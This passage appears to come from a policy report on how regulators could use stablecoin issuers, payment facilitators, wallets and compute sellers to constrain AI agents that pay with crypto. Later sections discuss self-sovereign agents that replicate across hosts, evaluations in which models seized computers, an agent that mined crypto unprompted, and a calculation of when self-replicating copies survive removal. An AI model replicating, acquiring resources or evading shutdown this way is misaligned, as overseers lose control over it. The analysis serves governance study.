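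Their figures for the money left in the pools conflict more seriously. Cristodaro and colleagues say that the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking. But deposits minus withdrawals in their table come to about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, roughly twice the most that could have remained if the pools had kept shrinking. This makes the New York Fed's finding that the pools recovered during 2023 more credible. *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, from CCAF, a University of Cambridge research centre, also finds that deposits persistently exceeded withdrawals after the sanctions.

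The October 2025 study had only 13 weeks of data from after the delisting. Its conclusion that the damage was lasting was reasonable at the time, but Bitquery's later data show that deposits recovered and passed their earlier peak by 6.2 per cent.

A few people account for much of that money. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026) reports that the mixer took in about $57 million on 23 July, its busiest day of the year to that point, and that $44 million of this came from one thief in under two hours. ForkLog's *Tornado Cash TVL Reaches Historic High Near $1.2 Billion* cites a report that attributes the record balance to funds linked to one crypto entrepreneur. Large deposits from one person also give other users less privacy than the size of the pool suggests.

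### Blocking, fear or an empty pool

Refusals by relays and builders can't explain a fall of 70 to 90 per cent, because they delay users by only seconds. It is more plausible that users lost convenient access, that they feared breaking the law, or that the pools emptied and no longer hid anyone.

Losing the website and the main node providers must have mattered. Cristodaro and colleagues found that the number of first-time users fell by more than 90 per cent within four weeks. They take this as a sign that the mixer's damaged reputation put newcomers off more than technical barriers did. But newcomers also need a website most, so we would expect the same fall if access was the problem.

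Other evidence points more clearly to fear of legal consequences. The pools for the largest deposits emptied first, although a person moving 100 ETH can easily afford technical help and has more to lose in court. Use fell about as much on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to US firms, as on Ethereum. Brownworth and colleagues found that users reacted most strongly, builders less and validators least, which suggests that blocking by block producers was not the main cause. Deposits recovered when the delisting in March 2025 ended the legal threat to users, even though the developers still faced prison. This evidence is not conclusive, because the delisting also left wallets and node providers free to restore access, and wallets on all three chains share software.

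The third explanation is a bank run. Cristodaro and colleagues argue that each withdrawal left the remaining users with less anonymity, which gave them a reason to leave too. This probably sped up the exit in 2022, since a mixer, unlike a lender or an exchange, is useful only if strangers use it at the same time. It is a less convincing explanation for why use stayed low, because the pools on Ethereum had largely refilled by the end of 2023 but weekly transactions had not recovered.

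The study had no comparable unsanctioned mixer, and its data couldn't show whether users moved to other services, so nobody can say exactly how much each of the three causes contributed. Legal fear and lost access together probably explain most of the fall. Both had the most effect on people with something to lose. North Korean hackers don't fear American courts, and the pools kept processing withdrawals. A sanction can therefore deter an AI agent's operator who is identifiable and has a bank account, even if no gatekeeper can stop the agent's transactions.

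### Has DeFi removed the chokepoints or moved them?

Fletcher, Martinez and Schwarcz (2026), in *Regulating DeFi Platforms*, take the first view. Banks, brokers and exchanges kept records, checked customers and watched for fraud, and regulators used them to supervise the public. Replacing these firms with smart contracts, they write, "eliminates the chokepoints that historically enabled oversight and consumer protection". They want regulators to require DeFi platforms to have safeguards in their design and to hold their builders and operators accountable.

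They cite Vanessa Villanueva Collao for the opposite view, that DeFi only redistributes and reconfigures intermediaries. Denton's argument about AI agents depends on a similar view.

Forsage, the opening example in *Regulating DeFi Platforms*, fits the second view better. It presented itself as a DeFi investment platform that ran by itself. US prosecutors charged its founders in 2023 with running a $340 million pyramid scheme, and Fletcher and colleagues note that the founders had tampered with its contracts. People controlled it all along, and the Justice Department could name them. The proposed remedy also depends on there being someone who can change the platform or be punished for building it. The remedy could not add a safeguard to the Tornado Cash pools, so for contracts like these the rule would have to apply before launch.

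Tornado Cash supports the first view, but only for its ether pools. The sanctioned contracts handled ether without any gatekeeper that could be ordered to stop them. The mixer's USDC pools did have a chokepoint, because Circle could freeze what they held, and did.

Fletcher and colleagues are more convincing when they say that DeFi splits up the functions of the old intermediaries. A bank knows its customer, sees the payment and can refuse it. On-chain, it is usually an exchange that knows the customer's name and an issuer that can freeze the asset. The remaining gatekeepers are few and large enough for a regulator to give them orders. But to do what a single bank does, the regulator has to combine the information and powers of several of them before the money moves into an asset that none of them controls.

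## How AI agents pay on-chain and whom they depend on

An AI agent that pays through x402, Coinbase's payment protocol for agents, needs up to six parties to cooperate, and Coinbase can be three of them. Any one of the six could stop a payment, so in that sense these agents depend on the dominant firms, and the third premise is true. A regulator's leverage depends on how easily the agent or its operator could replace each party.

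### One payment, step by step

Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that a website sells for 3 cents.

1. The agent, which runs on a model provider's servers, sends the site an ordinary web request.
2. The site replies with "402 Payment Required", an old web status code that hardly anyone had used. The reply states the price, the token, the network and the seller's address.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move 3 cents of USDC from its address to the seller's. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
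4. The site passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks it, submits the transfer to the network and pays the gas.
5. On Base, Coinbase's sequencer puts the transfer in a block. The USDC contract checks both addresses against Circle's blacklist and moves the money.
6. The site sends the forecast.

All this takes about a second. The facilitator can't redirect the money, because the signature covers the recipient and the amount.

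| Party | How it could refuse | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Close the operator's account | Another provider, or a model the operator runs itself |
| Wallet provider | Decline to sign | A wallet whose key the operator holds |
| Seller | Decline the request | Another seller |
| Facilitator | Decline to check or submit the transfer | Another facilitator, or the seller itself |
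| Sequencer (Coinbase, on Base) | Leave the transfer out | Another network that the seller accepts |
| Issuer (Circle) | Blacklist either address | A new address, or another token that the seller accepts |

Most of these refusals block a single purchase, but a refusal by the wallet provider or Circle can lock up the agent's whole balance.

Facilitators are a weaker chokepoint than their market shares suggest, because a seller can switch to another one or submit the transfers itself. Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base, and Coinbase submitted 63.5 per cent of the payments. The HHI is about 4,400, higher than for block building, though it is only 292 if each of the 129 addresses that submitted payments is counted as a separate party. On Ling and colleagues' estimates, gas costs between a tenth and a quarter of a cent per payment. This is at least ten times the figure in Coinbase's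 white paper, but a seller could still absorb it on a 3-cent sale.

The largest facilitator may also be hard to identify from the ledger. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) attributes nine in ten x402 payments on Base in August to twenty wallets funded from a single source. Bitquery's analysts could not identify the owner. The address publicly labelled as Coinbase's facilitator submitted none of that month's payments. A regulator could probably find the wallets' owner by asking a few of the sellers.

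A refusal by the sequencer or Circle can also come too late. If a site delivers before the money moves, the refusal hurts the seller and doesn't stop the agent. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which collects problems that developers reported in agent software, describes a project in which the seller's program checked the authorisation and did the work but never completed the transfer.

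In *Who Pays the Agent?*, a study for the trading firm Keyrock, Harvey finds that Coinbase and the payments company Stripe each cover five of the six layers in this kind of payment system. One order to Coinbase could therefore take effect at the wallet, the facilitator and the sequencer. But if Coinbase successfully resists the order, the regulator loses all three at once. The 99 per cent chance of success in the earlier example does not apply here, because it depended on three separate firms giving the regulator three independent chances.

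Circle has also built Arc, its own network for stablecoin payments, and initially chooses the validators, according to *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*, written testimony by Circle's president (Tarbert, 2026). An agent paying in USDC on Arc would depend on Circle to issue the token and, at least at first, to choose who produces the blocks.

### Cards, bank accounts and AP2

An agent can also pay with its operator's card, but it must show the merchant and the bank that the operator agreed to the purchase. Google's AP2 addresses this with mandates, signed records of what the user has allowed the agent to buy. AP2 can work with cards or stablecoins because it doesn't move money itself. OpenAI and Stripe's ACP lets an assistant complete a purchase inside a conversation, and MPP, by Stripe and the payments network Tempo, handles payments between machines by card or crypto.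 Visa sells merchants a single connection that supports several of these protocols (S&P Global, 2026).

Agents that pay by card are much easier for a regulator to constrain, because the bank that issued the card can identify the operator and decline the payment without help from an exchange or a stablecoin issuer. The bank can often recover the money later too, whereas a completed USDC transfer has no equivalent of a card refund claim. Denton's argument is therefore strongest for agents that use cards, where it doesn't depend on DeFi re-centralising.

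The card system also has gaps. Visa's *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up*, written with the data firm Artemis, points out that if someone tricks an agent into a bad purchase, the user, the company running the agent, the model's developer or the merchant could be responsible. Dispute rules assume one identifiable order, which may not exist when agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour.

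Visa expects cards to handle consumer-sized purchases and stablecoins to handle small payments between programs. Harvey puts 76 per cent of x402 payments below 30 cents, roughly the fixed fee on a card payment. If payments do divide this way, on-chain gatekeepers would see most of an agent's payments but only a small share of the money it spends.

### Limits inside the wallet

A wallet can restrict an agent with a spending limit, a list of approved recipients or a rule that a person must approve certain payments. How well these controls work depends on where the developer puts them.

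| Where the limit is | Who can change it | Whom a regulator could order |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own instructions or program | The operator, and possibly anyone who can trick the agent | The operator |
| The wallet provider's servers | The provider, and the operator through its account | The provider or the operator |
| A smart contract that holds the money | Whoever holds the contract's controlling key | The holder of that key |

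A spending limit is weakest when it is written in the agent's instructions, because an agent that misunderstands a payment may misunderstand the limit too. A smart-contract wallet enforces the limit separately from the agent, but the wallet company can't tighten it without a controlling key. Limits enforced on a provider's servers suit a regulator best, because a provider such as Coinbase could lower the limit for every agent wallet whose keys it holds, even if the operators objected.

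A cap on each payment does little by itself to limit an agent's total spending. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that has paid the same address almost three times a second since mid-July. At that rate, an agent with a limit of $1 per payment could spend about $250,000 in a day. A daily limit of $50 would cap the total no matter how many payments the agent made.

People can't approve payments at that pace either, so human sign-off makes sense only for payments that are unusually large or go to new recipients. Lists of approved recipients work well for regular suppliers. Of the sellers on Base that took at least 1,000 payments in July, 96.8 per cent were still trading in August. But nine in ten of August's sellers were new, and an agent restricted to an old list couldn't have bought from them.

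Many developers have not built such controls. Missing safeguards were the most common problem in Jin and colleagues' sample, at 118 of 377 reports. One tool let an agent run any command on its host computer, and another wrote secret credentials into its logs. Some projects responded by separating the signing key from the agent or adding a confirmation step, but only about half of all reports led to a substantive response.

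### How much agents spend

Published figures for x402 differ more than tenfold. The protocol's own site, x402.org, gave $24 million for 30 days, while the data firm Allium gave about $3 million and Artemis less than $2 million, according to CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth*. Noah Levine of the investment firm a16z challenged the x402.org data featured in Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (March 2026), according to MEXC's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth*.

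Later counts, including one from the analytics firm TRM Labs by Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, show where such gaps come from.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | May 2025 to April 2026 | x402 payments | 176 million | $73 million |
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | x402 payments, minus identified tests and self-dealing | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
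| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | Listed facilitators on Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Known facilitators on three networks | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to early August 2026 | Known facilitators on Base | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | Any USDC transfer of this signed type on five networks | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

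Bitquery's total is so high because it includes transfers from other services that use the same kind of signed transfer as x402. A single contract that moves USDC between blockchains accounts for 88 per cent of the value. The remaining $317 million still includes transfers from a trading venue and an ordinary shop checkout.

Bitquery's estimate for agents, by contrast, is too low. Bitquery estimates that agents on Base and Polygon moved a combined total of about $57,000 in August, but 5.7 million one-cent payments on Polygon alone add up to that amount. The fast-paying wallet on Base would add roughly $55,000 a month.

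Self-dealing accounts for most of the rest. Submitting a payment costs the payer almost nothing when the facilitator covers the gas, and services with more payments place higher in public rankings. Ling and colleagues identified such payments by tracing who funded each wallet and where the seller's receipts went. In one cluster, 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments, totalling $415,765, to a single address. That address returned 98 per cent of the money to the original funder, for whom the whole exercise cost about $7,000.

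By value, 54 per cent of the payments in the study were provably fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group. Another 17 per cent moved between linked wallets, and could include a company's internal accounting for real customers. At most $20.3 million could therefore be real trade. Only $187,861 can be shown to have gone from an apparently unconnected payer to a service in Coinbase's public catalogue, but many real sellers may not be listed there.

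Hodge used simpler tests, removing self-payments, sellers with fewer than ten buyers, and bulk flows from one or two payers, which left $25.6 million. Together with Visa's $15.0 million and Ling and colleagues' ceiling, this suggests real purchases through x402 came to no more than about $15 million to $26 million in the protocol's first year or so.

It is harder to say how much of this AI agents spent, because a fixed script and an AI agent leave the same record. Dune, a widely used data service, still puts all x402 payments in a table called "agentic payments". Hodge looked for payers who made small payments of varying amounts. A stricter version of this test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the screened value passed, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million since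 May 2025. Hodge acknowledges that this may be too low, because an agent that buys the same thing repeatedly looks like a script. It could also be too high, since a script can pay varying prices.

The typical payment size is also uncertain. Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent, but $15.0 million across 109.6 million payments averages about 14 cents. Visa's description may fit the median.

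### Where the figure of 98.6 per cent comes from

Articles often state that 98.6 per cent of AI agents' payments settle in USDC. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, repeats the figure and credits Keyrock. Harvey, in a study that Keyrock produced with Coinbase, Tempo and the agent platform Virtuals, reports that 98.6 per cent of 176 million x402 payments were in USDC.

The figure is therefore a share of the number of payments made through one protocol, x402, whose standard setup uses USDC. It leaves out agents that pay by card or through other crypto systems. Coinbase, which developed x402, also has a commercial interest in USDC.

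As a description of x402, it is well supported. Hodge's count did not restrict the token and found that USDC made up 99.6 per cent of the value. Circle's chief executive gave 99.3 per cent in August, according to TheCoinrise Media's *Circle CEO Says USDC Handles 99.3% of x402 AI Agent Payments* (2026). (The studies by Ling and Jin can't confirm it, because they counted only USDC.)

Self-dealing doesn't overturn the finding either. Even if only 15 per cent of USDC payments went to outsiders, the share Ling and colleagues found on Base, and every payment in another token was real, USDC would still account for about 91 per cent of real payments. So Circle could block nearly any x402 payment made today, but the figure is weak evidence about agents in general.

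### What such a small market can show

The data show which firms the standard setup relies on and that developers mostly accept it, but not what developers would do if those firms became obstructive. USDC is the default, and few agents have had a reason to leave it. None of these studies reports a regulator ordering a firm to stop an agent's x402 payments, so we don't know how quickly agents would switch.

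Market shares could also change quickly. In November 2025 three wallets paid themselves 27 million times, about a fifth of all the payments in Ling and colleagues' study, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that about 4,000 wallets account for roughly 90 per cent of spending, even after Visa and Artemis removed suspicious payments. A few large customers could move most of the genuine market to another token or network.

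At current volumes, Coinbase would also lose little money by obeying an order to refuse all agent payments. A 1 per cent fee on the $639,049 that Jin and colleagues counted would bring in about $6,400 a month. Its compliance now would therefore be weak evidence of how hard it would resist an order if agents spent billions.

### What authorities said in 2026

The US House Financial Services Committee discussed payments by agents at a hearing on 2 September. Bill Foster, a Democrat, argued that a legally traceable person must stand behind any agent operating in finance, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*. Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) records that he had asked in June whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent. At the hearing, Bryan Steil, a Republican,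 asked whether the smart contracts that trigger payments between agents needed more work. Tarbert agreed and said the industry was in the "early innings".

Tarbert wrote in his testimony that agents can pay within limits set by people and should not remove legal identity, human accountability or supervision. He told the committee that without US stablecoin rules, agents might use offshore dollar tokens with weaker backing. Circle would benefit from keeping that business, but the concern is reasonable. He also warned in his testimony that a country that overuses its position in a financial network gives others a reason to build alternatives. A regulator that routinely froze agents' wallets would run the same risk.

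Singapore's proposals are more specific. On 3 July the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a white paper on safeguards for agents in finance, developed with eight companies including Circle, Visa and Mastercard. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) describes a design in which a system confirms an agent's identity and authority before it acts, finds the rules that apply and checks the action against them. The system then allows the action, allows it but flags it for review, holds it for a person's approval or blocks it, and logs every decision.

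This is close to what a regulator would want in an agent's wallet, but the paper is not binding. The authority told parliament on 5 August that its general guidelines on AI risk, which it is still finalising, will cover agents. The design also needs a financial institution to run the checks, so it can't restrain an agent that signs with its own key.

PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that financial officials in different parts of the world raised two similar problems on 16 November. They want institutions to remain accountable for the agents they deploy, and to be able to tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move the customer's money. AP2's mandates are one possible way to show that authority.

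From 10 July 2027, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will prohibit exchanges and custodial wallet providers from keeping anonymous crypto accounts. Although the EU did not write this rule for AI agents, an operator who uses a custodial wallet in the EU will have to be identifiable. The ban does not cover makers of wallet software who have no control over their users' coins, and it is unclear whether a facilitator that only forwards signed transfers counts as a regulated provider.

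### What control over payments can achieve

Identity checks by exchanges and custodial wallet providers can tie some agents to an operator. Public registers of agents are much weaker evidence. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 entries in the main register, but Hodge notes that its ownership claims are voluntary and unverified. The link between agent and operator also weakens when agents hire other agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes a chain in which an institution delegates to an agent that relies on outside models, data sellers, wallet operators and further agents. Identifying the institution doesn't show that each step followed its instructions.

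The most dependable use of this leverage is to cap losses. A cap that would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift would restrict a malicious agent just as well. But it has to apply to all of an operator's wallets combined, or the operator can avoid it by splitting the money among them.

Gatekeepers can also halt payments from an address they know about, but it is hard to notice when they should. The US travel rule applies only to transfers of $3,000 or more, and at the average payment of 5.5 cents in Jin and colleagues' data, an agent would have to make about 55,000 payments to move that much. Monitoring would need to cover how often an address pays and whom it pays, because the amounts alone are too small to stand out.

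A gatekeeper that handles only the payment cannot tell what an agent is trying to do. An agent that buys someone's address to deliver a parcel makes the same transfer to the same seller as one that buys it to help a stalker. The seller sees the request and may be able to ask questions. The model provider sees more, since the agent's instructions pass through its servers, but a financial regulator usually has no authority over the provider.

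An AI agent can do some kinds of harm without making a new payment. It can misuse a password its operator gave it, publish private files or spread false claims through free accounts, using computing power the operator has already paid for. Freezing the agent's wallet would not interrupt any of this until the next bill came due, and the operator could pay that bill by card.

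## AI agents with no accountable operator

If an operator pays an agent's bills by card, freezing the agent's wallet is less effective, but a court can order the operator to switch the agent off. The hard case for regulators is an agent that holds its own keys, pays its own running costs and has no operator who can be found or who could stop it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the fullest version of such software a *Self-Sovereign Agent*, which is also their paper's title. They acknowledge that none exists yet, but think one is possible in the near term.

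### Hidden operators and missing ones

An operator who is hiding is a familiar problem for the police. The operator has something to lose, probably wants to spend the agent's profits, and can shut the agent down once found. But if the operator has died or given up every means of control, finding the person who launched the agent doesn't stop it. Even if a court can punish that person, the agent keeps running, just as Tornado Cash's pools could not be stopped by convicting its developers.

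| | Operator can still stop the agent | Operator cannot stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators can find the operator | Order the operator to stop it | Punish the launch and use gatekeepers against the agent |
| Investigators cannot find the operator | Trace payments and servers to a person | Use gatekeepers alone |

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of design fiction about agents that outlive their owners, points out that logging, oversight, incident response and liability all depend on a link between the agent and a person.

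Having a wallet does not break that link. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey that Juels co-edited, list the idea that it does among the field's misconceptions. A wallet lets an agent pay without asking anyone, but whoever runs its servers can still shut them down. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence:

1. A human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computing power and money.
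2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs, but its host can still stop it.
3. The agent copies itself to new hosts, so no single host can stop it.
4. The agent also revises its own strategies and code as conditions change.

An agent at level 2 or above can lack an operator if the person who launched it disappears, but it becomes hard to stop only at level 3.

Automaton, an open-source agent template from a project called Conway, aims for level 2. An agent built on it must earn its running costs and stops when its wallet is empty, according to Bankless' *fight for web4*. But Conway sells the cloud machines these agents run on, and its closed-source server handles the accounting and checks the payments, according to a page from the crypto exchange OKX. One order to Conway could therefore stop every agent that uses the standard setup.

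### Four properties of blockchains, three kinds of harm

Marino and Juels start from four properties of blockchains: accounts and contracts are hard for outsiders to control, payments are irreversible, addresses carry no names, and smart contracts pay automatically when their conditions are met. Automatic payment lets two strangers make a deal without trusting each other or a court.

Their next premise is that agents make mistakes, can serve criminals and may pursue goals that nobody intended. Because money helps with almost any goal, an agent may seek it as a means to something else. Marino and Juels cite researchers at Alibaba who found that an agent they were developing had begun to mine crypto without being told to. Agents can also work faster than people and in greater numbers. Marino and Juels conclude that combining agents with blockchains creates three new kinds of harm. In their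 running example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

| Kind | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Others struggle to stop or undo what the agent does | The contract goes on taking victims' money, even after the agent stops |
| Anonymity | Others cannot tell which agent acted, or whether one did | Investigators can't link the scheme to the agent or count similar schemes |
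| Automaticity | The agent can recruit helpers and suppliers who don't know or trust it | The agent offers an automatic reward for a crime that would benefit it |

The evidence for autonomy is the best of the three, because the Tornado Cash pools kept running under sanctions. But Marino and Juels generalise too far when they write that contracts mostly cannot be changed. They cite Forsage, among other schemes, for its lasting harm, but its founders changed its contracts.

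Marino and Juels accept that several factors would make the harms milder. Besides the controls at ramps and in stablecoin contracts, they mention that some contracts have built-in "escape hatches", that Ethereum's community has reversed transactions at least once, and that the public ledger can help investigators.

A public ledger helps investigators much more when an agent's operator is hidden than when it has no operator, because an agent without one may never cash out through an exchange. But the ledger also shows whom the agent pays. If the agent rents a server with crypto, the payment can lead investigators to the company that runs the server.

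Another objection is that these are old blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator. Marino and Juels reply that agents bring scale, a tendency to err and goals of their own. That answers only part of the objection, since human fraudsters already use contracts that nobody can stop. The clearest difference is that police can arrest a human fraudster, which usually ends their part in the scheme. This difference applies only to agents without an operator, a much smaller group than the one Marino and Juels write about.

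### Rules that need a person or a place

Qu and colleagues argue that rules based on location or legal entity may work poorly against self-sovereign agents, which can move between hosts and countries and pay through networks that need nobody's permission. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports that Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, keeps organisations legally accountable for what their agents do. This entity-based approach achieves little if no organisation is behind the agent. The agent's maker may also be hard to identify. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of a loose group of programmers with no central structure, and warns that responsibility could become so diffuse that it loses its force.

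Some proposals would make businesses check the agents they deal with. *How to Count AIs* would require agents that take economically significant actions to register through a legal entity called an A-corp. Businesses that failed to check the registration could share liability, and unregistered agents could lose access to legitimate finance. Gong proposes "Know Your Agent" checks on an agent's identity, capabilities, authority, the evidence behind its actions, and who can pause it or put things right. An agent with no operator fails these checks because no legal person is responsible for it and nobody can pause it. The checks can stop honest businesses from dealing with such an agent, but they can't control its behaviour.

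Qu and colleagues also consider giving such agents a limited legal personality, so that courts could fine them and require them to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that people could use this status to avoid liability, and would also hold liable those who launch or profit from an agent. A fine also requires money that somebody can seize, which excludes ether held under the agent's own key.

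The claim about location and legal entity is right about the agent itself, but it is much weaker for the agent's suppliers, because every computer an agent runs on has an owner and is in some country.

### What the agent must still buy

Qu and colleagues say an agent can fund itself if its expected revenue E[R] over some period covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transaction fees) + C(failed attempts)

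They cite one system that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week, and an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. With similar running costs, that agent would have had at most $32 left. It also earned the money through a publishing platform, which could have closed its account. The $639,049 in x402 payments that Jin and colleagues counted on Base in 30 days would cover fewer than 900 agents at $1 an hour for that period, even if every payment was genuine income for an agent.

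Trading has been an unreliable source of income. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) studied ten DeFi investment projects that call themselves AI agents and found that median returns were negative on every platform, while the top 1 per cent of profitable wallets took 81.4 per cent of the gains. Most of these agents did not trade autonomously, and the data end in November 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what a newer model could earn. If gains stay this unequal, most self-funding traders would run out of money, but a few could cover their own costs for years.

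Computing power is the one thing every agent needs. An agent can pay a company to use its model, or it can rent machines and run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. If it rents machines, the model provider is no longer a gatekeeper, though the agent may be slightly less capable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Allen and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a large open model, can run on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $5,400 a week, although the same machines could serve many agents at once.

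*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) reports that researchers see computing power as a useful means of control because supply is concentrated, large amounts are easy to detect and measure, and sellers can exclude customers. Refusing to host an agent also works faster than freezing its wallet, because the agent stops at once if its only host turns off the machine.

These advantages mostly concern the training of large models, which takes huge amounts of computing. The identity checks in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would apply only to customers above a set threshold, and an agent on 16 chips would almost certainly be below it. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that checks are harder for companies that run models, because they receive vast numbers of small, automated requests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider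 can split its work among other providers or countries. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that misuse would stand out in a customer's usage. It also reports that critics consider identity checks by cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules.

Small sellers of computing therefore resemble block builders, in that a refusal works only if nearly all of them refuse. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that copies itself, whose copies persist if new ones start faster than hosts remove old ones. If each copy starts another every 10 days and survives for 20 days, on average, the number of copies tends to grow. If copies start and fail independently, a single initial copy still has a 50 per cent chance of eventually leaving no survivors (the removal rate divided by the copying rate), but five initial copies have only a 3 per cent chance (0.5⁵). If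 hosts keep average survival below 10 days, the copies eventually die out, however many there were at the start and even if some last longer than 10 days.

Sellers of computing are thus a stronger chokepoint than stablecoin issuers when an agent needs a data centre or has a single host, but probably not when the agent is small and can move between hosts.

### Can models get money and computing power unaided?

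The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives scores for 11 tasks an AI system would need to complete to copy itself across the internet. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and two models had passed 60 per cent by summer 2025. The wider set of tests includes buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services use, so it is also relevant to how far regulators can rely on those checks. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

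The tasks were simplified, and the AI Security Institute thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself in the real world or would try to without being told. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that systems at the time could not combine the necessary skills over long periods.

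Both assessments are now old. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which implies a sixteenfold increase between August 2025 and December 2026. It also tested whether models could take over computers instead of renting them. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded on one target in 6 per cent of the runs it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81 per cent, according to Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1*. Theft is a more serious problem for this kind of control than any way of disguising payments, because an agent that steals computing power needs neither a seller nor a wallet. The computers' owners can still remove the agent if they notice it.

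There is less evidence on whether agents can earn money. Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive benchmark that measures an agent's revenue and running costs together. They cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects, but models have improved far too much since then for that figure to be a guide. The published scores therefore provide much stronger support for the claim that models can acquire computing power than for the claim that they can keep paying for it.

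### Safeguards before and after launch

Marino and Juels want developers to test agents before release to see whether they misuse crypto and whether they can learn to use it without being given the tools. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) offers a benchmark for part of this, testing whether agents pursuing an economic goal respect regulations and limits on information, fairness and data use. It treats safety as separate from skill, because an agent can raise profits by breaking the rules. Testing is especially valuable for agents with no accountable operator because it happens while someone is still responsible for them. Its main weakness is with open-weight models. The AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, so a good result for the original is weak evidence about a modified copy.

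Requiring human approval for unusual transfers works when an agent has an operator who can give it. If there is no operator, a wallet provider or stablecoin issuer would have to require proof that a person approved the transfer, and Marino and Juels suggest evidence such as a biometric check in a mobile app. That might stop an agent that can't find a person to complete the check. But Qu and colleagues note that agents can already hire people online, and a hired stranger could approve a transfer without being accountable for it. Issuers would also have to impose the check on millions of ordinary holders, because they can't tell which addresses belong to agents.

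Monitoring is difficult for the same reason. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* found that public blockchain data alone cannot reliably show whether software or a person made a decision. Registers of agents don't solve this, because an agent avoiding control has no reason to register. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) also classed only 0.9 per cent of the registrations it studied as genuine. It would be more practical to look for fraud and theft, whoever commits them, using the systems that exchanges and analytics firms already have.

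A switch that turns off a harmful contract has to be in the code before launch, and somebody trustworthy has to hold its key. Developers of agent software could include such a switch by default in the contracts their agents write. This would help with mistakes, such as a faulty contract that drains its users' money, but it would do little against an agent that writes its own code and acts to keep the contract running.

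Contracts that reward crimes have no direct access to outside information, so they have to rely on a service called an oracle to report whether the crime took place. This is a weakness because Allen and colleagues expect that the oracle would often need an AI model to interpret news reports, and the model could refuse if it recognised the contract's purpose. They warn that a rogue oracle could remove this safeguard by answering every request.

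## Moving to another jurisdiction

AI agents without an operator are still hypothetical, but crypto firms and their customers have for years gone abroad to avoid rules. Jurisdiction shopping means choosing to register, keep assets or do business in a place because its rules are lax. If agents' operators or the gatekeepers that agents depend on can do this easily, a regulator's leverage won't last and the fourth premise fails.

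### Three ways to move

A firm can relocate, a user can switch to a foreign provider, and activity can shift to another token or blockchain. These moves undermine different conditions for regulators' leverage.

| Move | What the regulator loses | What it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| A firm relocates | Legal reach, and sometimes knowledge of which company is responsible | A hold on the firm's customers, banks and reserves |
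| A user switches to a foreign provider | A domestic gatekeeper that is costly to bypass | Power over the user, and over the user's bank |
| Activity shifts to another token or chain | The same, and any power to freeze if the new token has no blacklist | Power over firms that exchange the new token for dollars |

A firm can sometimes escape regulation without moving an office. *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers (oVASPs)*, published in March 2026 by FATF, the body behind the travel rule, describes how French investigators asked a French exchange about certain customers. The exchange replied that another branch of its group served them. In several such cases, the branch was in a country with weak crypto rules or none. In a Spanish case, the supposed branch was an independent data-processing company with no licence, and it disputed the investigators'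 right to ask.

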